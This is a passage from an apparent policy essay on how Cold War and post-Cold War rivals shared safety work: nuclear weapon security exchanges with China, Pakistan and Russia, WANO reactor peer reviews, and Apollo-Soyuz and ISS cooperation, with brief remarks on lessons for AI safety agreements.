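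Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and work towards weapon safety. The State Department instead limited the exchange to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The main result was a demonstration, at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. China's weapons laboratories were less interested in this than in science. Their former director, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of their 20,000 employees worked in that area.

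### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate American companies that had launched satellites on Chinese rockets. The committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories, and its January 1999 report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

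A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah then reviewed the damage. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it judged that Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might be valuable for safety and for command and control. That advice had little effect. By then the press was focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted data. Prosecutors never charged him with spying.

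Hecker, who ran Los Alamos until 1997 and so has a stake in the question, thinks the Cox report did great harm. He and the Jeremiah panel agree that some espionage occurred, but they dispute whether it was a reason to end the exchanges. The Americans already knew of the informant's evidence while the exchanges were going on, and nobody has shown that the secrets leaked through them.

American agencies discouraged further contact and China broke it off. In 2004 Hu Side said he wanted to resume, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, required an official American letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his government to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The condition was partly a matter of honour, because the Cox report had persuaded many Chinese, even relatives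 of the country's celebrated bomb designers, that the designers had merely copied the Americans.

Cooperation continued with civilian bodies. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at eleven facilities near the venues that together held seven million curies of radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises a non-governmental Stanford programme on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism, which ran from 2014 to 2020. Hecker isn't sure how much of the improved practice reached the Chinese weapons complex, because the Americans had lost direct contact with it. Russian weapons laboratories began working with Chinese ones in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, mostly on weapons science rather than safety.

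### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Ding's third case covers Pakistan from 1998 to 2003. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and came under American sanctions. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that extremists, or sympathisers inside the Pakistani armed forces, might get hold of a weapon. The United States committed about $100 million to basic security, such as fences, helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but supplied no locks for the weapons.

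Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a secret switch with which the United States could disable their weapons. American assurances could not remove this fear, because a lock that Pakistani engineers could open and inspect fully would also be vulnerable to a thief. Without that access, they would have to trust the United States about what was inside. Teaching them to build their own lock would have solved the problem for Pakistan, but it would have required explaining how the device connected to a warhead. Pakistan later announced that it had developed coded locks itself.

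Washington had its own reasons to hold back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so the legal argument against helping, which was weak in China's case, was much stronger here. Other governments might also have concluded that they could defy the treaty, build a bomb and then receive American help with it. On the Pakistani side, a full discussion of safety would have required officers to describe the weaknesses of their arsenal to a country that some of them suspected of wanting to seize it.

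### Russian warheads and American money

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their income and far fewer guards protected its nuclear materials. Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. Some of the American and Russian scientists had already met at the joint nuclear tests of 1988. They began with physics, including experiments that used explosives to generate intense pulses of electrical power, then moved on to the security of plutonium and uranium. Hecker describes this as work between peers. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted about 45, so Russian designers had much less to learn from a careless remark than Chinese designers did.

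In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which allowed their laboratories to share unclassified technical information. Engineers from both sides worked together on ways to detect tampering with warheads and on a monitoring system called TOBOS. Ding considers this exchange, which lasted until 2007, a successful transfer of complex safety technology and credits the trust that earlier joint work had built. Each side still kept its warhead designs secret, and Russia never let American security teams into its main warhead assembly plants.

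The laboratories' work was part of a much larger effort. In December 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Later budgets were often about that size, adding up to roughly $8 billion over two decades. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for cranes, cutting equipment, secure railway wagons and storage. It helped remove more than 3,000 long-range warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by the end of 1996. By 2013 it had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy over 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines.

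Arms treaties already obliged Russia to destroy many of these missiles, so the programme was not responsible for the whole total. It probably made the work faster and safer, since Russia was short of money. Critics in Congress objected that spending American money on dismantling old missiles freed Russian money for new ones. In 2002 new projects stalled because the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was committed to its arms control obligations.

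American auditors could inspect how the Russians used the equipment, but audits didn't prevent waste. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of missile fuel. In 2002 Russia disclosed that it had already used the fuel to launch satellites.

### Buying 500 tonnes of weapons uranium

In February 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads over twenty years. That is enough for 20,000 bombs, by a common rule of thumb of 25 kilograms each. Russian plants diluted the uranium into reactor fuel before shipping it.

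The dilution is a simple mass balance. Suppose the weapons uranium contains 90 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, the material mixed with it 1.5 per cent, and the finished fuel 4.4 per cent. Each tonne of weapons uranium then yields

(90 − 1.5) / (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 30.5

tonnes of fuel. For 500 tonnes this gives about 15,000, close to the 14,446 tonnes that Russia delivered. The fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for most of the period, and Russia earned about $17 billion.

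American monitors visited the Russian plants and installed instruments that measured the flow and enrichment of uranium in the pipes. Russian monitors could visit American plants to confirm that the fuel went to power stations and not to weapons. The monitors did not need to see any warheads, which avoided the most sensitive part of verification but meant that the Americans could not be fully certain which warheads the metal had come from.

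The serious disputes were commercial. The American buyer paid for the enrichment work but not for the natural uranium that went with it, and Russia struggled to sell that uranium in a falling market. Russia suspended deliveries in 1998 and resumed them after the US government bought some of the unsold uranium for $325 million in 1999. The last shipment arrived on schedule in December 2013.

The other programmes ended less neatly. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement, which dated from 1992 and shielded American contractors from taxes and liability. By then Russia could pay for its own dismantling and no longer wanted to be seen as receiving aid. When the agreement expired in June 2013, a narrower arrangement continued the work on nuclear materials but not the work on missiles. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department restricted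 its scientists' contacts with Russian colleagues. That December Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help guarding weapons material at Russian sites.

### Testing the explanation

Ding's account fits all four cases. But Russia differed from China and Pakistan in many ways besides the trust between engineers, and each difference suggests another explanation.

The most familiar explanation is political risk, and the Cox report is the best evidence for it. The scandal around the report explains why the exchanges ended and failed to recover, but not why they had never included locks. American officials had refused China's request for locks in the early 1980s, when relations were good and no scandal was looming. By the time the report appeared, the State Department had kept warhead safety off the agenda for five years.

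The law and the fear of encouraging proliferation explain much of Washington's reluctance to share safety devices with Pakistan. They explain less of its reluctance with China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear power. The law mattered more to officials who already had doubts about sharing, and when Washington wanted to work with Russia on warhead safety, the two governments negotiated an agreement that made it possible.

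Another objection is that a state with good locks will keep its weapons on higher alert. By most accounts China and Pakistan stored warheads apart from their missiles in these years, and locks might have encouraged them to stop. Russian missiles were already on high alert, so better safeguards could hardly have raised the danger there. This objection predicts the same pattern of sharing as Ding's explanation, with one exception. Podvig notes that early Soviet long-range missiles probably also had their warheads in storage, yet Washington still told Moscow about the locks. American officials may have thought a hint was too small to change how the Soviets kept their weapons, or they may have expected the missiles to go on alert anyway.

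Hecker's account creates a more awkward problem for Ding. By the end of 1994, scientists at Los Alamos and Mianyang got on well and wanted to discuss weapon safety, but their governments did not give them the chance. Ding could reply that a handful of visits does not create the deep trust his argument requires, and that the Russian laboratories had far more contact with the Americans. RAND similarly concludes from the locks that a record of engagement between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But the Russian contacts became deep because Washington, frightened by the Soviet collapse, had permitted and paid for them, so trust between engineers may have been as much a result of political permission as a cause of it.

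Tacit knowledge also gave Washington a reason to refuse. Hecker came to believe that Chinese scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how the Americans ran a weapons laboratory, from training young designers to testing computer codes against experiments. Such methods stay useful after information about a given warhead is out of date. China later built a science programme to maintain its warheads without testing, largely on the American model, and set up a graduate school inside the weapons complex to pass on its older designers' know-how. Ding considers long contact between engineers necessary for sharing a complex safety device, but that contact would also have taught the Chinese more about how the Americans ran their laboratories.

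## Reactor operators inspecting one another after Chernobyl

The skill of running a power reactor safely is also hard to write down, but operators have much less reason than weapons designers to keep it from a rival. Soviet and American power stations did not compete for customers, and an accident at either could turn voters against both. Operators on the two sides of the Cold War acted on this shared interest only after Chernobyl.

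### How the Soviet Union disclosed the accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon and told the outside world nothing. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff first searched their own plant for a leak. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident in public until 14 May. The delay led to the early notification convention that autumn.

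In August a Soviet delegation gave the IAEA in Vienna a report of several hundred pages, and its leader, the chemist Valery Legasov, spoke for about five hours. The delegation told Western experts, who had expected evasion, that the operators had disabled safety systems and that this type of reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled. It left out that Soviet specialists had known since 1983, from tests at another plant, that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Legasov was a deputy director of the institute that had overseen the reactor's design. In 1986 the IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted the Soviet emphasis on operators' mistakes, but in 1992 they revised their account and gave the design more of the blame.

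On 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Soviet committee for atomic energy signed a memorandum on the safety of civilian reactors. Joint working groups studied subjects such as fire protection and how radiation makes reactor vessels brittle. The memorandum excluded military reactors, which kept the risk low that sensitive information would leak.

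### Why the operators organised themselves

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect member plants. They did this partly because they expected the public and the regulator to punish all of them for failings at the worst plant.

After Chernobyl, that reasoning applied across borders, but an American or French utility had no authority over a Soviet plant. On 15 May 1989, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, nearly all of the 150 bodies running nuclear plants, from 31 countries, gathered to sign the charter. The operators also wanted to improve the industry's public image. Lord Marshall, who ran the British electricity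 board, told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

WANO's members are private and state-owned operators, so it is also a precedent for an agreement that includes private AI companies. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and a coordinating office in London. The regional structure made it easier for Soviet operators to join, but it also limited how much East and West inspected each other. The Moscow and Paris centres ran the first joint review between two centres in February 2017, at the Rovno plant in Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

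### A peer review, step by step

*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (2003) describes how WANO conducted reviews in the early 2000s. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, safety researchers on a European Union project, based it on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff.

The plant asks for the review, and WANO treats the station manager as its customer. WANO staff make a preliminary visit, and the plant prepares an information package for each reviewer. The team has a leader, a deputy and normally two reviewers for each subject. A full review covers ten subjects, including operations, maintenance, chemistry, training, fire protection and emergency preparedness, so it needs about 22 people. The team members come from other nuclear plants, whose owners lend their time, and WANO covers only direct costs.

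The visit takes three weeks. The reviewers spend the first on training and getting to know the plant. In the second, they watch people work, talk to them, and compare what they see with WANO's written criteria. Each day they meet as a team to challenge each observation by asking "so what", and also meet with the plant's staff, who can correct errors of fact. In the third week they group the observations into findings and draft a report. A senior outsider, the exit representative, joins at the end to make sure the team agrees on the report.

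Three to five weeks later the team leader presents the final report to the station manager and the company's chief executive. Fixing the problems is up to the plant. The same leader usually came back after 12 to 18 months to see what had changed.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

WANO keeps the report confidential. The IAEA has also sent review teams to plants since 1982, at the request of governments. Wahlström and colleagues observe that the IAEA's reports often become public and are therefore quite diplomatic. They argue that a plant's staff will admit more to visitors who will not publish what they hear. Even so, WANO's team leaders had to soften blunt statements, and some staff saw the visit as a burden.

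Other reviews they mention weaken the case for secrecy. In the 1990s the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had all its nuclear plants reviewed and posted the full text on its website. The findings led it to shut several plants for long periods. But a company that commissions a public review is probably ready to hear bad news, and a Soviet manager in 1989 might never have invited foreign inspectors if their findings were going to be published.

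In the United States, the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project sought safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that it keep them private. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports, reasoning that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering such information. The regulator could therefore learn from reports that people living near the plants could not read.

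Secrecy also lets a company choose what to publicise. In July 2026 Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, announced the result of a visit by 13 reviewers from WANO's Moscow centre to its floating power plant in the Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) quotes Rosatom as saying the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director added that the findings put the plant level with Russia's best. Outsiders cannot check either statement against the report.

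### Governments questioning governments

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It relies on reports instead of visits. The Convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants, and each member must submit a report every three years for other countries to review, according to the British nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026). It does not apply to the Arctic plant, which floats, but WANO's reviewers can examine that plant.

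Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety read one another's reports and send written questions, then meet in Vienna in groups that mix countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with none. For the April 2026 meeting, the 98 members (97 states and the European body Euratom) asked 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). France received more than 240 questions and sent questions to more than 80 countries, according to its regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

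Thirteen members submitted no report, and China was among eleven that were late. Thirty-three asked no questions, though most of them have no nuclear plants. Each group had to reach its conclusions about each country by consensus, which gave that country a say in how others described it. Across all the groups, members identified 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and made 57 suggestions.

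Only twelve members had put their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting, though the rest go up 90 days later unless the country objects. That is still far more public than anything WANO does. But nobody visits a plant under the Convention, so the other members see only what a government chooses to write. The two systems overlap a little, since INPO helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

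### Did the reviews make reactors safer?

Wahlström and colleagues report that half the world's plants had hosted a review by early 2000, and WANO expected to reach the rest by 2005. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer after 1990. But in the same years regulators tightened their rules, Western governments paid for improvements to Soviet-built reactors, and owners learned how much money a shutdown cost them. Because the review reports are secret, outsiders cannot test whether plants improved more after a review than they would have anyway.

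Major accidents are too few to settle it. Tom Mitchell, in a speech as WANO's chairman in its thirtieth year, counted three that had damaged a reactor core at a commercial plant: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Two came before WANO existed and one after. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years by 1989 and have added roughly 15,000 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, each accident would have had a one in four chance of falling in the earlier period, and the chance that at least two of the three did so would be

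3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 ≈ 0.16.

So chance alone would produce a record this favourable about one time in six. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the industry founded WANO in response to an accident, and the years before such a decision will naturally look bad.

Reviewers' return visits provide more direct evidence, which is mixed. Wahlström and colleagues report that the same observations kept recurring. They suggest that findings may be too abstract to act on, that some reflect organisational dilemmas with no good solution, or that managers are too busy. WANO's staff told them they had no clear view of how to deal with the recurring observations.

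Fukushima exposed a different weakness in the reviews. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a WANO member, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO analysts had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the roughly six metres the plant could withstand. The company did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the disaster. Reviews of how people work are poorly suited to catching such a danger, since a well-trained crew can run a badly protected plant. Wahlström and colleagues had remarked in 2003 that it was unclear how the reviews covered long-term strategic issues. It is not public whether a WANO team ever asked TEPCO about tsunamis.

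WANO then began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up after two years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. It also began reviewing company headquarters, where decisions such as TEPCO's are made, and opened a Hong Kong office whose specialists review new reactors, most of them in China, before they start up. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes a further change, in which WANO sends the chief executive a confidential score that ranks each plant's safety against the rest of the world industry. Peter Prozesky, who then headed WANO, told the EPRI Journal (2017) that he wanted chief executives to discuss their scores with one another, which would add peer pressure without making the scores public.

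Governments changed less. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to require owners to bring existing plants closer to modern standards. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration of principles.

### Since the seizure of Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported that WANO's board moved Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's nuclear plants, from the Moscow centre to the Paris one on 31 March. The two centres and Energoatom had agreed on the change before the invasion, so the war was not its only cause. Both countries' operators stayed in WANO.

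That October, WANO's chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said the organisation would normally have sent a team to Zaporizhzhia immediately but could not do so until its people would be safe there. The board also resolved to let no member plant become isolated, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. Even without the shelling, a review would have been difficult because it begins with an invitation from the plant's management, and Vladimir Putin had just decreed that the plant belonged to Russia. Ukraine called the decree null and void. By November 2026 Russia's regulator had licensed three of the six reactors under Russian law, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026).

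Members of the Convention had the same dispute over who could speak for the plant. After the 2023 review meeting, 40 governments and Euratom complained in a *Joint Statement* (2023), published by the Canadian regulator CNSC, that the agreed summary had left out their discussion of the seizure. In 2026 Russia itself tried to report on the plant. The UK argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to do so and that accepting Russia's report would undermine the whole process. Members still agreed on a summary, which mentions a country that had lost control of an installation through armed conflict but does not name Ukraine. A footnote refers readers elsewhere for the objections.

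The meetings continued, but they did little for the reactors at Zaporizhzhia. All six have been shut down for more than four years, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. The IAEA keeps staff at the plant permanently and has negotiated local truces so that engineers can repair the power lines. The plant lost its outside power for the 28th time on 25 November 2026, and Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine began a ninth truce on 5 December. During the outage, the plant ran on diesel generators. On 1 December its managers told the IAEA that they had received 100 tonnes of fuel for them, reportedly the first delivery since March.

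## Joint space missions between rivals

Engineers who plan a joint spaceflight don't need to see as much of each other's technology as plant operators who inspect one another's plants. Each side designs and builds its own vehicle, and they jointly design only the part where the vehicles meet. Each has to tell the other the dimensions of its docking ring, its cabin pressure and its radio frequencies, but little about its engines or computers. This limits how much technology leaks, and rivals might be able to divide some AI safety work in the same way. The first big test was the Apollo-Soyuz flight of July 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

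### Agreeing on a docking ring

For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union rejected or ignored American offers to cooperate in space. In May 1970 it accepted a proposal for a common docking mechanism that would let either country rescue the other's crews. *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives two possible reasons. Soviet engineers may have wanted the technology, since their spacecraft had failed to dock in 1968 and apparently again in 1969. Or Moscow may have wanted the prestige of flying as an equal partner while relations were improving. Moscow also had reason for caution, because it ran its military and civilian space work as one secretive programme.

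Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a five-year space agreement in Moscow on 24 May 1972 that included the joint flight. NASA's negotiators had pressed for specific goals because the vague promises in a 1962 agreement had produced little.

Five joint working groups did the engineering in meetings in Houston and Moscow, and the work was slow. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (web copy at Apollo Explorer), quotes the notes of Pete Frank, the American chair of the first group. He wrote in July 1972 that translations could not be trusted and that saying something in Russian took about twice as long as in English. The communications engineers did better by using diagrams and pictures.

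Joint drawings had already worked well for the docking group. In the last week of March 1972, four Soviet engineers led by Vladimir Syromyatnikov came to Houston. Americans drew the capture ring and the structural ring, and Yevgeny Bobrov, a Soviet engineer, drew the latches at the same drafting table. Another American then checked that all the dimensions were compatible. They finished the four sheets of drawings seven weeks before Nixon and Kosygin signed the agreement for the joint mission. According to Apollo Explorer, the engineers updated the drawings five times but made only minor refinements.

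Earlier docking systems had a probe on one ship and a cone on the other, so two ships with the same half could not join. The new mechanism put the same kind of ring, with three guides and a set of latches, on both ships, and either ship could be the active one. The active ship extended its ring towards the other until the guides slid past one another and the latches caught. Its ring then absorbed the remaining motion, lined the ships up and retracted, pulling them together until a second set of latches closed to form an airtight seal. Apollo's ring was active for the first docking, on 17 July 1975, and Soyuz's for the second, two days later.

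Each country built its own docking mechanism to what a US government paper held by the Ford Library Museum calls a "single set of interface design specifications". The Soviet version was mechanically more complex, but that did not matter as long as the two faces fitted. Because only the fit mattered, compliance was easier to check than it usually is in arms control. The engineers tested a two-fifths scale model together in Moscow, and a ring that departed from the drawings would have failed to latch.

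### Joining two kinds of air

The cabins were harder to match. Apollo flew with nearly pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of the pressure at sea level. Soyuz carried ordinary air at about 760. A cosmonaut who floated straight from one to the other would have risked the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles. The risk depends on the ratio between the nitrogen pressure in the body and the pressure around it. Air is about 79 per cent nitrogen, so for this cosmonaut the ratio would have been

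(0.79 × 760) / 258 ≈ 2.3,

and doctors prefer to keep it below about 1.6. Breathing pure oxygen for a couple of hours beforehand would have flushed out enough nitrogen, but it would have used up much of a short visit.

Giving both ships the same air would have been the simplest solution, but it would have left neither ship any margin. Apollo's cabin could not operate above 325 millimetres of mercury, and the Soviets, worried about fire, would not let oxygen exceed 40 per cent of the air in Soyuz. At those limits, the oxygen pressure would have been 0.4 × 325 = 130 millimetres, compared with about 160 at sea level, though people can live on that.

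Apollo Explorer recounts that in October 1972 the Soviets offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz while the ships were docked. They settled on roughly 520 millimetres of mercury. At 40 per cent oxygen, that leaves about 310 millimetres of nitrogen, or 1.2 times the total pressure in Apollo's cabin. The lower ratio let the crews skip the long wait to clear nitrogen from their bodies before moving into Apollo.

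Apollo and Soyuz still had different cabin pressures, so the Americans built a docking module, which NASA describes as an airlock and transfer corridor. Astronauts entered from Apollo, closed the hatch behind them and let in nitrogen until the pressure matched that in Soyuz. Then they opened the hatch at the other end. NASA put as much of the extra equipment as it could into the module so that Apollo needed few changes.

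The Americans learned somewhat more from the arrangement than the four sheets of drawings contained. To discuss the lower pressure, the Soviets had to explain that Soyuz made its oxygen chemically, and the Americans found out that no Soviet spacecraft had ever carried pressurised gas. They also learned, almost by accident, that the Soviets planned to have a second Soyuz ready.

### What critics feared would leak

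American critics objected to the cost, which was $214 million for NASA plus $100 million worth of leftover Apollo hardware, and some newspapers called the flight a space circus. Critics also argued that it let the Soviet Union pose as a technological equal and gave it American space technology, and that the docking system was pointless because Apollo would never fly again.

William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget, asked the CIA about the technology. The CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975) records the answer that Carl Duckett, the agency's head of science and technology, gave in June 1975. Duckett thought the Soviet gains "fairly minimal", because much of the information about Apollo was already public. He expected the main gain to be exposure to more efficient American methods of training crews, and he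 saw very few technical benefits for the United States. Proxmire remained opposed, arguing that the flight endangered the astronauts and that the Soviets would gain more.

Thomas Stafford, who commanded the American crew, and Chris Kraft, who directed the space centre in Houston, said afterwards that the main thing the Soviets could have learned was how NASA managed its programmes, but both doubted that the Soviets could apply it. In the most sensitive exchange of equipment, the Americans lent the Soviets an Apollo radio transceiver. Apollo Explorer reports that there was no sign the Soviets had taken it apart, and NASA was already replacing that model with a new one for the Space Shuttle.

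Kraft and Stafford had reputations to protect, and Duckett spoke before the flight, but a 1980 Congressional Research Service report, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, agreed with them. It found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" from technology given away by either side. Other observers still believed that the Soviets had picked up valuable knowledge about command and control and about managing complex systems. Neither camp could prove its case, because management know-how is tacit and, unlike a technical drawing, leaves no record when it passes to a rival.

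Critics paid less attention to what the Americans learned. Apollo was already well documented in public and the Soviet programme was not, so NASA probably learned more from each joint meeting than the Soviets did. Kraft thought the Americans had discovered many things about the Soviet programme, though he admitted they could have found out some of them in other ways.

### From a lapsed agreement to a shared station

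The two governments renewed the agreement in 1977 and planned to dock the Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station. The combination made technical sense because Salyut could keep crews in orbit for months and the Shuttle could carry heavy cargo up and down. Planners assumed a first flight in 1981, but neither government committed to it. By 1978, with relations worsening over human rights, the White House was unsure it wanted to be seen in another costly spectacle with Moscow, and it gradually set the project aside. In 1982 the Reagan administration let the agreement expire as one of its sanctions over martial law in Poland.

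France, by contrast, did not interrupt its work with the Soviets to make political protests, and it had worked with them longer and more steadily than any other Western country. French officials considered a technology sensitive only if it had a direct military use, and they were more confident than the Americans that they could seal sensitive instruments inside their packaging.

Washington and Moscow signed a new space agreement in 1987, but crews did not fly together again until the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992 George Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to an exchange of crews, which grew into the Shuttle-Mir programme. Between 1995 and 1998 the Shuttle docked nine times with Mir, the Russian space station, and seven American astronauts lived on board. The docking mechanism descended from the Apollo-Soyuz ring and came from the same Russian design bureau. NASA paid Russia about $400 million.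 The United States acted partly to keep Russian engineers employed at home instead of selling missile technology abroad.

Americans living on Mir also had to rely on Russian judgement. In February 1997 a fire filled the station with smoke, and in June a cargo ship hit it and punctured one of its modules. An American was aboard each time. Some members of Congress wanted NASA to stop sending people, but NASA reviewed the risks and kept to the schedule.

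The International Space Station, whose first module reached orbit in November 1998, made the partners more dependent on each other than Apollo-Soyuz had. Air drag slowly lowers the station's orbit, and Russian engines push it back up. Russian thrusters also turn the station when the American gyroscopes that normally hold it steady reach their limit. American solar arrays supply most of the electricity, including much of what the Russian segment uses. In an emergency on Apollo-Soyuz, the ships were to undock and each crew was to follow its own country's orders. The station's partners can still send their crews home separately, but neither can easily detach its half and keep it working.

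### How the dependence has held since 2014

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, because the Shuttle had retired in 2011. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, mocked this dependence by suggesting that they use a trampoline. NASA kept buying Soyuz seats, eventually at around $90 million each, until SpaceX began flying astronauts in 2020.

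Dmitry Rogozin was running Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He responded to new American sanctions by asking who would stop the International Space Station from falling out of orbit onto the United States or Europe. That July his successor, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave the station after 2024. The same month, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats, so that an American would fly on each Soyuz and a Russian on each SpaceX capsule. The swap ensures that if one type of capsule stops flying, the station still has someone aboard from each country to run that country's equipment. Russia did not follow through on leaving, and in 2023 it committed to stay until 2028.

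In July 2026 Roscosmos's current head, Dmitry Bakanov, announced an extension of the station's operations through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). He had just watched a Soyuz carry two Russians and an American to the station, and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had travelled to Baikonur for the launch. In October Bakanov said the seat swaps would also run to 2030, at the Americans' request, and a Russian deputy prime minister said talks were under way on keeping the station until 2032. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* reported both statements. A NASA spokesman confirmed the extension of the swaps in November, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

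The most serious recent strain has been technical. Air has leaked for years from cracks in a small tunnel at the end of Zvezda, one of the Russian modules. In 2024 the head of NASA's advisory committee on the station said the Russians thought continued operation was safe, the Americans did not, and neither could convince the other. In June 2026 the leaks worsened, and NASA ordered its astronauts to shelter in their capsule and prepare to leave. The order came amid a disagreement with Russia over how to repair the cracks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). The astronauts soon returned to normal work (Billings, 2026, *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*).

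The limited interface contributes to this problem. Each side keeps authority over the hardware it built, so neither has to explain its design or accept the other's orders. That works while a fault affects only one side's hardware. But a leak in a Russian tunnel can drain air from the whole station, and NASA can only try to persuade the Russians to act, keep the hatch closed or leave.

The dependence is also weakening. American cargo ships have shown they can raise the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life.

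### China

China has never taken part in the station. In April 2011 Congress added the Wolf Amendment to a spending bill. The amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, prohibits the agency from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it. Congress has renewed the clause ever since. Later versions allow an exception if NASA certifies in advance that a contact carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no official implicated in human rights abuses. NASA may still meet Chinese officials at multinational meetings.

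Wolf objected to Chinese espionage and human rights abuses, and to the Chinese military's control of crewed spaceflight. The same objections applied to the Soviet Union in 1972. But the Soviets had a long record in orbit, so the Americans could learn from them, whereas China had not yet docked two spacecraft when the amendment passed in 2011. Congress was also more worried by then that the other side would gain more from cooperating, and the amendment prohibits even a project with a narrow interface.

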